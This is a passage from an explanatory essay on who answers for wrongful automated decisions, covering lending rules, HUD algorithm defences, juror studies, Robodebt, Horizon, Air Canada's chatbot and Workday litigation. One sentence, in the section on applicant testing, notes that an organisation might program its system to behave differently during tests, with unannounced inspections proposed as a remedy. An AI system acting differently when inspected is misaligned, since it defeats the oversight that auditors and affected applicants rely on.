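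The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) made a much larger change to the same regulation, effective 21 July 2026. It removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The regulation had referred to the test since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

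The change applies to loan officers and models alike, but it may help lenders more if they use models. Much of an auditor's evidence about a model concerns its effects, because a model has no motives and writes no emails that could reveal them. A counterfactual test in which changing only the applicant's race reverses the decision might still help to prove unequal treatment, but a finding that the model gives lower scores to applicants from postcodes where most residents are Black would be less useful as evidence than before.

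Lenders can't count on this protection everywhere. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework* (2026) warns that courts may disagree with the bureau's reading of the Act. The National Fair Housing Alliance reported in September 2026 that 14 state attorneys general had said they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment.

Mortgage lenders get a more direct reward for automation. Fannie Mae, a government-backed company, buys home loans from lenders, who normally have to guarantee that each loan meets its rules and may have to buy back any that doesn't. Fannie Mae's *Limited Waiver and Enforcement Relief of Representations and Warranties* (2025) waives the part of that guarantee that covers the borrower's creditworthiness when the company's own program, Desktop Underwriter, approves an eligible loan. The waiver applies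 only if the data the lender entered were complete, accurate and honest, and the lender met the program's other conditions.

Under the waiver, Fannie Mae bears the loss if the program misjudges a borrower whose income the lender entered correctly. The lender is still exposed if the income was wrong, although Fannie Mae offers separate relief for some data that the program has validated. The waiver also doesn't cover the condition or value of the property.

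Suppose an experienced loan officer finds an unusual borrower convincing, but the program returns "Refer with Caution". If the lender approves the loan anyway, it doesn't get the waiver, even if the officer's judgement is better. Lenders can also get relief from errors in calculating self-employed borrowers' income if they use an approved tool and nobody manually overrides its result.

WBK's *Fannie Mae Announces Updates to Selling Guide* reports that Fannie Mae has extended the relief to certain debts that the borrower didn't disclose and that surface after closing. The change applies to cases submitted from the weekend of 15 November 2025 and excludes mortgage-related debts.

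The arrangement makes sense for Fannie Mae because it controls the program and can test it on a huge number of loans. But it is a contract between a buyer and a seller of mortgages, so it doesn't help a borrower whom the program wrongly turned down, or protect the lender if that borrower sues for discrimination.

### The housing department's algorithm defences

In 2019 HUD, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, proposed protecting algorithm users from claims by people the algorithm had harmed. The proposal concerned disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, which covers renting, selling and financing homes. A landlord or lender could defeat a claim about a model in any of three ways:

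- It could show that none of the model's inputs was a substitute for a protected characteristic such as race, and that the model predicted risk or served another valid objective.
- It could show that a recognised third party was responsible for creating or maintaining the model.
- It could show that a neutral third party had analysed the model and found it statistically sound, predictive and free of substitutes for protected characteristics.

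HUD argued that models could extend credit to underserved communities and that companies needed guidance on how to defend them. It justified a defence for companies using industry-standard models by saying that they might not know which factors the model used. It also said that suing the developer would fix the problem for the whole industry, while suing one user would only remove the model from that company. Claimants could respond that the company had misused the model, or that the expert it relied on wasn't neutral.

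The first defence was technically weak because inputs that reveal little about race individually can reveal a lot in combination. The second would have rewarded lenders for knowing less about their models, since a lender that built and tested its own would have had to defend it in detail, while one that bought a standard product could have pointed to the supplier. Upturn (2019), a research and advocacy group, called the defences safe harbours based on "vague or superficial criteria". It said a proper investigation would probably need design documents, training data, code and test results.

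After receiving 45,758 comments, HUD dropped all three defences from its final rule in September 2020, calling them "unnecessarily broad". It replaced them with a defence based on accuracy. If a model was too strict with a protected group, HUD reasoned, the members it approved should default less often than similar borrowers outside the group. A lender could defend itself by showing that approved members of the group defaulted at least as often.

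This test can miss discrimination. Suppose a lender approves all 1,000 of its white applicants, of whom 900 have a 2% risk of default and 100 have a 9% risk. It also has 1,000 Black applicants, of whom 200 have a 2% risk, 600 have a 7% risk and 200 have a 9% risk. Its model marks down certain postcodes and so refuses the 200 with a 9% risk. The approved Black borrowers default at a rate of about 5.8% and the white borrowers at 2.7%, which makes the model look lenient towards Black applicants, even though it refused 200 of them with the same risk as 100 white applicants it accepted. Comparing only borrowers with the same risk wouldn't reveal the discrimination either, because they default equally often and the refused applicants have no repayment records.

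New America's *HUD's New Rule Paves the Way for Rampant Algorithmic Discrimination* objected that it wasn't clear how the new defence would work, and that HUD hadn't let the public comment on it. The rule never took effect. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked it on 25 October 2020, the day before it was due to start, and HUD reinstated its 2013 rule in 2023, according to the department's 2026 proposal.

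Under the 2013 rule, a claimant must first show that a practice has a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose. The claimant can still win by showing that another practice would serve that purpose with less discriminatory effect. This last step could make models easier to challenge than people. Equally accurate models often disagree about individual applicants, so an expert with the training data could train several and look for one with a smaller gap between groups, which isn't possible with a team of loan officers.

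In January 2026, HUD proposed removing its disparate-impact rules altogether and leaving the matter to the courts. It still described the removal as a proposal in a supplementary notice in August. Removing the rules alone wouldn't end disparate-impact claims, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. Without a HUD rule, anyone using an algorithm would have neither a special defence nor a federal regulation setting out how to justify a model.

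### California's credit for testing

In California, testing an automated decision system for bias can help an employer defend itself against a discrimination claim, but it doesn't guarantee immunity. The state's rules on these systems in employment took effect on 1 October 2025 (California Civil Rights Council, *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination*, 2025). The rules don't require anti-bias tests, but they make evidence of testing, "or the lack of evidence", relevant to discrimination claims and to the employer's defence, according to Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace*. A court can consider how good and how recent the tests were, what they found, and how the employer responded.

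Suppose a company tests its screening tool every year, finds that it favours men, and has the supplier correct it. If a rejected woman sues, those tests may help the company, but they would probably hurt it if it had found the gap and kept using the tool uncorrected. According to Mondaq's *California's New AI and Automated Decision Rules*, failing to test may also become part of the claimant's case. One lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry 'Backdoor' Mandate for Audits* (2025) calls this "kind of a backdoor way of mandating a bias audit".

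The rules also require employers to keep data from these systems for at least four years, which reduces the temptation to delete records. They cover any computational process that makes a decision or helps a person make one, so an employer can't avoid them by having a recruiter approve the tool's choices.

Lawyers interviewed by Bloomberg Government said that nobody has settled what counts as an audit, and that credible outside auditors may be hard to find. To compare groups, employers also need to know applicants' race and sex, which many don't ask for. A small employer may rely on tests that its supplier chose and ran. Despite these practical difficulties, California's approach fits the liability problem better than HUD's 2019 proposal did, because the protection depends on the quality of the evidence and bad results are still taken into account.

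### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

The share of errors proved also depends on who decides the case. American juries often decide whether a doctor acted reasonably, and some legal scholars feared that jurors would punish doctors for following unusual advice from a computer. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 US adults, and analysed about 1,350 of them after excluding those who failed comprehension checks.

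Each participant read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies less risk of liability.

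Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint themselves, so the doctors' views matter more there than a jury's. The average ratings were:

| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | High dose, AI agreed | High dose, AI disagreed |
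|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German doctors' third figure as 60.07, an obvious misprint for 6.07.)

In 2020, the AI's agreement raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor chose, while choosing the standard dose raised it by 0.68. In the later American sample, the increases were 0.42 and 0.29 points. The AI's agreement therefore mattered more than following standard practice in both studies, but its effect was about two thirds smaller in the later one. Public attitudes may not have changed that much, because the later study worded its question differently.

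These results give doctors a reason to follow the software. When it recommended standard treatment, all four groups judged a doctor who rejected the advice more harshly than one who accepted it. When it recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no clear protection, even though that meant giving standard care. In 2020 accepting the unusual advice earned a slightly higher rating, and in the later samples the ratings for accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent.

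Liability may discourage doctors from overruling software, which is a problem for a hospital that wants them to catch its mistakes. Suppose a doctor thinks the AI is wrong to recommend the standard dose. If she overrules it and the patient suffers, jurors may think she ignored good advice. If she follows it and the patient suffers, she can defend herself by pointing to both the AI's recommendation and normal practice. Albright's bail study, in which judges seemed to feel safer with an algorithm to point to, suggests that this kind of protection can change decisions.

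The experiments don't show how real trials would end. Participants gave ratings instead of verdicts, didn't discuss the case with other jurors, and didn't hear experts from each side. They also judged a doctor who used an AI system, not a hospital that had replaced the doctor with one. Tobia and colleagues add that a doctor's overall risk also depends on how likely the treatment is to cause harm, so a doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong may still be safer overruling it.

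### Less outrage at an algorithm

People also seem to judge organisations less harshly when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) describes eight experiments with more than 3,900 participants in the US, Canada and Norway. Participants read about gender discrimination in hiring by either an algorithm or a person. They were less outraged when the algorithm discriminated, and less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable.

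The researchers attributed the difference to participants' belief that an algorithm was less likely to be motivated by prejudice. A company also got less credit for reducing gender inequality when an algorithm was responsible than when its employees were.

If milder reactions to algorithmic errors reduced the share of the grants model's errors that applicants could prove in court from 10% to 8%, the office's bill would fall from $600,000 to $480,000. That is still twice what the officers cost, so milder reactions might not outweigh better evidence. They could matter more where the law requires proof of intent, since jurors who see no prejudice in an algorithm may struggle to see intent in the company that used it. Motive should matter less where claimants only have to prove a discriminatory effect, though jurors may not follow the law perfectly.

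### When the records go to the other side

Records protect an organisation less if its opponents can get them. In American civil cases, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs in a copyright case, a scale of disclosure that would be impossible with staff notes. A claimant who obtained the grants office's logs could search them for other applicants with the same problem, which an officer's few lines of reasons would rarely allow.

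In the EU, trade secrecy doesn't automatically keep such evidence from a court, as the Dun & Bradstreet credit case showed. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

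The directive makes that proof easier. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can rebut this. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer that saved money by keeping poor records could therefore have to pay damages because of them.

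These rules cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with some exceptions for business use. They could help a patient injured by faulty diagnostic software, but would rarely help someone wrongly refused a loan, a job or a hardship grant, because financial loss and discrimination alone aren't grounds for a claim. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove.

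### Insurers leave the risk with the buyer

An organisation with insurance may not pay these claims itself, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These apply to systems that create content or responses, so they probably wouldn't apply to an ordinary scoring model. Lawyers could argue about whether they apply to a decision model that returns only a probability. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drew up an exclusion for policies covering directors and professional mistakes that would be much harder to avoid, because it applies to almost any use of AI.

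Insurers have reason to be cautious even if a model makes fewer mistakes. The 12 successful claims a year against the officers' decisions come mostly from unrelated errors, so the bill would usually stay between about $120,000 and $380,000. The model's 300 wrongful refusals might all come from one flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone proves the flaw, in which case all 300 applicants win, and that otherwise none do. The expected cost is still $600,000, but the bill is either nothing or $6 million. If many offices use the same model, an insurer could face all of those bills in the same year.

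Other insurers treat the ability to test a model as a reason to cover it. In 2025 the company Armilla began offering insurance, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by underperforming AI tools. It assesses a model's performance before insuring it, and the policy can pay out if performance later falls well below the assessed level. An insurer could similarly use the office's test results to set a premium. If the office can't get cover at a reasonable price, it will have to set aside money for the $6 million year itself.

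## Who answers when an automated decision is wrong?

Setting money aside for claims settles who pays for a wrongful refusal, but someone must also explain the refusal and fix its cause. A model can't do either, and it can't face the consequences that Bovens's definition requires. Retraining may prevent its next mistake, but a person has to decide to retrain it. The idea that computers cannot be held accountable goes back to IBM in 1979, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, proposes questioning a person or organisation responsible for the AI instead. That works only if such a party exists and has the power to put things right.

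### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. We normally blame a machine's maker or operator because they could have known what it would do and controlled it. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither could predict, so Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame either.

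Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets, and the commanding officer didn't choose this one. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

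The grants office could face a milder version. Suppose its model has learned from past cases that a large one-off deposit usually means undeclared income, and it refuses a grant to a widow whose neighbours had collected money for her husband's funeral. Perhaps nobody was careless. The engineer tested the model on thousands of files, but none contained a funeral collection, and the head of the office bought a product with good test results.

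The usual reply is that responsibility doesn't always require blame. An employer has to pay for the damage when an employee drives a company van carelessly, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The law can likewise make an office that uses a model liable for the model's errors. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a responsibility gap depends on the arrangements people make and isn't an inevitable result of complex technology. The head of the office also knew more than Matthias's argument suggests. She couldn't predict this refusal, but she knew from the tests roughly how many wrongful refusals to expect, and she chose to accept them.

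This reply is convincing for loans and benefits, where a new decision and some money can repair much of the harm, but less so for the soldiers killed in Sparrow's example. Even in the grants office, the compensation would come from public funds, so the people who chose the model might lose nothing. The widow also needs someone in the office who can reverse the decision against her.

### Decisions that nobody can change

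In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, describes organisations in which no one answers for a wrong decision. He calls this an accountability sink. For example, an airline cancels a flight, and the passenger complains to a gate employee who has no power to change the policy. The managers who wrote the policy never hear the complaint. Davies's rule is that people can be accountable for a decision only as far as they can change it.

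One of his examples comes from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1999, where KLM staff put 440 squirrels through a shredder because the animals had arrived without the right import papers. No computer made that decision. An office with 40 officers and a rigid rulebook can also be an accountability sink, so it would be unfair to treat the problem as unique to models.

Replacing officers with a model can remove the people who might have noticed a pattern of wrong decisions and passed it on. If an office has only a model and a call centre, the call handlers may hear ten complaints about funeral collections in a month but be unable to reopen a file or tell anyone who can.

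The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite failure in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), in which someone who had little control gets the blame. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Many accounts of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island blamed the operators, who had misunderstood the state of the reactor. But a light on their control panel showed only that the system had sent a valve the signal to close, while the valve was stuck open.

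Both failures can occur in the same office. Its head can tell the widow that the model made the decision, and later tell a newspaper that an officer confirmed it. If that officer had 20 seconds per file and no authority to overrule the model, neither answer identifies the person who could have prevented the refusal.

### Robodebt

The two best-known examples of these failures in government are Australia's Robodebt scheme and the UK Post Office's Horizon system. Robodebt used a fixed arithmetic rule and Horizon was accounting software, so neither was a trained model. They are relevant because both organisations treated the computer's output as correct and left people to prove it wrong, and an organisation could do the same with a trained model.

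Robodebt, which began in 2015, was a scheme to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme often took a person's income for a longer period from tax records and averaged it across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have earned money while claiming to have none. According to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the method as used was inaccurate and unlawful.

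*Accountability and justice*, a report by an Australian Senate committee, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

Anyone with payslips and a calculator could check a Robodebt calculation, and the same figures always gave the same debt, so the scheme would have done well on repeatability. An auditor would have found the fault quickly, and many people did find it. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept it going until November 2019.

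Some of the people affected won their appeals. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal struck down the use of averaging in numerous cases. Each ruling could cancel one person's debt, but the scheme went on producing others. The tribunal didn't routinely publish these first-level decisions, so other people had trouble using them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-level decisions that raise important points of law or policy, and setting up a system to bring them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

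The consequences came late and fell mostly on public funds. The New Daily (2023) reports that the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019 and that the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. Most of that sum was refunds and cancelled debts. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million. An official inquiry found in 2024 that 12 current and former public servants had between them breached their code of conduct 97 times, but the government couldn't demote or fine those who had already left. The royal commission had recommended changing the law so that former heads of agencies could at least face a formal disciplinary finding.

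### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Post Office began installing Horizon, software supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of its branches, and when Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded that they repay it. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of those prosecutions. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, said that about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

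English law made the Horizon software hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't. A subpostmaster therefore had to point to a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records. In 2019, a lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters finally established that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. In 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions.

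Horizon is a serious problem for the claim that good records make an organisation more accountable. The Post Office had detailed records of every branch's transactions, and for years it used them to convict innocent people. Those records protected the Post Office because its opponents couldn't get the other records that would have shown the errors.

A presumption that the computer worked properly would help even less with a trained model. It would establish that the office's computer ran the right version of the model on the widow's file, but the model could have run as its developer intended and still have been wrong about the funeral money.

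### Blaming the software in court

Courts and legislatures have mostly refused to let organisations blame their software. In the best-known case, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares in 2022. The chatbot said that customers could apply up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already travelled. Another page on the airline's website said that customers couldn't apply after travelling, and the airline refused Moffatt a refund.

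In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada told British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Moffatt had only a telephone estimate of what the reduced fare would have been. Rivers accepted it because Air Canada could have supplied the real figure and didn't, so he assumed that the airline's evidence would not have helped its case.

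The decision applied old law to a new kind of software. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, cites a 1972 American ruling that held an insurer to a policy its computer had renewed. The firm also regrets that the tribunal had so little evidence when it found that Air Canada had been careless. The airline might have argued that it had trained and tested the chatbot properly and that the answer was wrong but not negligent. Good test records could have supported that argument.

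Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The practical effect may be small. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, found no case in which that defence had succeeded, and noted that claimants still have to prove everything they had to prove before.

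The statute also lets defendants present evidence about whether they could have foreseen the harm and whether someone else was partly at fault. The grants office could still argue that nobody could have expected the model to misread a funeral collection, which is close to Matthias's argument. It could also blame the supplier. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that under a Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026, using an automated tool is no defence to a claim of employment discrimination. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias, but doesn't have to.

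### When the supplier says the customer decided

*Mobley v. Workday* may show whether a supplier also has to answer for its tools. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, saying employers using its screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The claims now concern race, sex, age and disability.

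Lin ruled again in June 2026. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she allowed claims under California law even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in work history. Workday says the allegations are false and that its tools consider only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

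In November Workday asked Judge Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, which covers applicants whom Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened. Workday says that for the overwhelming majority of them there is no evidence that this happened. It also says that each employer chose which features to switch on, and that applicants described the same rejections and lack of replies from the 112 employers that had used a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

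Workday's comparison could be a good defence, because if people fare equally badly with and without the software, the software may not be the cause. But the comparison rests on what rejected applicants said in their declarations, and those applicants can't see how a tool ranked them. If Lin breaks up the group, each of the 15,000 would have to sue separately, and few could afford the statistical analysis needed to find a pattern. An employer might say it relied on Workday's ranking, while Workday says the employer made the decision.

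### Who gets the evidence

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) is the largest review of legal challenges to algorithmic decisions, covering 168 from 2012 to 2025. Stewart sorted them by how much evidence about the system the challengers obtained, and counted a court judgment, an official finding or a settlement of at least $50,000 as a win.

| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Unresolved | Wins among resolved cases |
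|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers with full or partial access won 101 of 109 resolved cases (93%), compared with 1 of 11 for those with none. The one success without access came in California, where officials reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry.

Giving every challenger the evidence probably wouldn't raise their success rate to 93%. Stewart says much of the gap must come from which cases reach the data. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and people who obtain the evidence and find nothing wrong may give up. Some cases may also win because of the same strengths that persuaded a judge to order disclosure.

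The way Stewart collected and coded the cases widens the gap further. The sample included only regulatory actions that had ended in a formal finding, a consent decree or a sizeable settlement, so all of them were successes. Government agencies and well-funded public interest groups brought 85 of the 109 resolved cases with access, and none of the 11 without. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as having none if their claim was general. A better argument could therefore move a case into the group with access.

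Stewart also coded every case alone. Two weeks later, Stewart recoded 50 of them and reached the same judgement about access in 47, but this check can't reveal a mistake that one person makes consistently. The paper also gives the number of losses among cases with access as seven, eight or nine in different places, though this hardly affects the 93%. The 9% is much less certain because it is based on only 11 cases, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 41%. If all 17 unresolved cases without access ended in wins, the rate would be 64%.

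Despite these problems, the sample still supports the more modest conclusion that a person who can't examine a decision has little to argue with, even after a detailed explanation. Four challengers received a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and all four lost. Six others lost despite full access to evidence, all in claims against online platforms. Stewart attributes these losses to Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. That explanation is too simple for at least one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which the Supreme Court decided on the separate ground that the company hadn't aided a terrorist attack.

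Canada's visa system shows how little published information can help an applicant. The immigration department uses a model to sort visitor visa applications by risk, and has published an assessment of the model's impact and an outside review. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The applicants still couldn't see how the system reached its results, and pieced together theories from one another's experiences. People who post on Reddit may not be typical, but the official documents would give any applicant little to use in an appeal.

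Stewart proposes letting people test the system themselves. Someone who received an adverse decision could submit up to 50 altered versions of her file to the version of the model that decided it. If a change that shouldn't matter reversed the result, she could appeal, and the organisation would have to justify the difference. For the grants office, 50 runs of a 5,000-token file would cost about one cent at Jev's prices. The widow could remove the funeral deposit and see the refusal become a grant. She couldn't run that test on an officer, so contesting decisions is one area where a model could leave applicants better off. An organisation might program its system to behave differently during tests, so Stewart suggests unannounced inspections. Applicants would still need an independent body that could overturn the decision.

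### Does a human reviewer catch the mistakes?

Many laws and company policies instead require a person to review the model's decisions about applicants. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms, because having a reviewer is reassuring, and that they shift blame to front-line staff.

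Experiments give some support to the first point. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

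A heavy workload can make human review almost meaningless. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of software that compared diagnoses with approved tests. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too short to read a medical file. Cigna disputed this account of its process.

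People can do better when they have information the model lacks. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). A technical fault had made the county's risk model show some wrong scores. Call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had spoken to the callers, could look up other records, and were free to disagree.

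The grants office could try to give its reviewers the same advantages, but this would use up much of the money it saved by automating. Suppose the model refuses 4,000 applicants a year, 300 of them wrongly. If each officer can properly reread 250 files a year, reviewing every refusal would take 16 officers. If they reversed half of the wrongful refusals and 5% of the correct ones, they would fix 150 mistakes and make 185 new ones. The office might still prefer that result if it considers refusing someone in need much worse than paying someone who isn't. Counting how often reviewers overrule the model wouldn't show whether they were improving its decisions.

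Financial regulators have also started to doubt human approval as a remedy. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, thought it more important for firms to retain overall accountability than to keep a human in the loop. British banks already have to name senior managers who answer personally to regulators for particular parts of the business. A similar rule for the grants office could make its head answerable for the model's wrongful refusals and give her the power to switch the model off. If the tribunal then asked why the office kept refusing people with funeral collections, she couldn't defend it by saying that an officer had approved each refusal.

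## Can people be made as auditable without being replaced?

The head of the grants office has been comparing a model with 40 officers who work as they do now, but she could also change how the officers work. If modest changes made their decisions nearly as easy to check as the model's, the argument for replacing them would be much weaker.

### Scoring the parts first

In structured judgement, a decision-maker scores fixed criteria one at a time before forming an overall view. An officer might score rent burden, loss of income, savings and health needs from 0 to 5, and note which page of the file supports each score. This makes it harder for one striking fact, such as a rude letter, to influence every score. If officers agree about rent but give the same illness anything from 1 to 5, an auditor can also see that the definition of health needs should be rewritten.

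Daniel Kahneman tried this in the 1950s, when he redesigned the Israeli army's interviews with recruits. Interviewers scored six traits separately, then closed their eyes and gave an overall rating. He recalled in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the old interviews had been almost useless for predicting how soldiers would perform, while the new ones were moderately useful. The final intuitive rating predicted performance as well as the sum of the six scores, so interviewers may not have to give up their overall impression if they form it last.

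There is more evidence from hiring. Paul Sackett and colleagues reviewed decades of studies in 2022 and estimated that ratings from structured interviews have a correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. Squaring those correlations shows that structured ratings account for about 18% of the variation in performance and unstructured ratings for about 4%. These figures measure accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence that structured interviewers disagree less with each other.

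If scoring added 15 minutes to each of the 10,000 files the office handles a year, it would take 2,500 hours, or the working time of about one and a quarter officers. Officers would also need a place to record facts that fit none of the criteria, or the office would repeat the mistake of the caregiving form that had no place for an amputation.

### What sentencing guidelines did

A guideline goes further by specifying what result should normally follow. The best-known example is American federal sentencing. Judges used to be largely free to choose any sentence up to the legal maximum. From November 1987 they had to use a grid that gave a range of months for each combination of 43 levels of seriousness and six categories of criminal history. They could go outside the range only for limited reasons.

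In a 1999 study, James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith compared judges' sentences before and after the US federal sentencing guidelines. Before the guidelines, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by 17%, or 4.9 months. In the first years afterwards, they differed by 11%, or 3.9 months. These averages capture differences in severity but miss disagreements about which defendants deserve longer sentences.

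In 2005 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were raising sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The ruling made the guidelines advisory. Crystal Yang found in 2014 that a relatively harsh judge gave sentences 2.8 months longer than an average judge did under the mandatory rules, and that this gap roughly doubled after the ruling. Judges still had to calculate the range from the grid, so it seems that much of the grid's effect had depended on appeal courts enforcing it.

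More uniform sentences weren't necessarily better. The guidelines treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine, following a ratio Congress set in 1986, and most people sentenced for crack were Black. A judge who thought the ratio unjust had little room to act on that view. The guidelines also gave prosecutors more influence, because the charges they chose, out of public view, helped determine the sentencing range. The grants office would face similar risks with either a strict points table or a model.

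### Second decisions and noise audits

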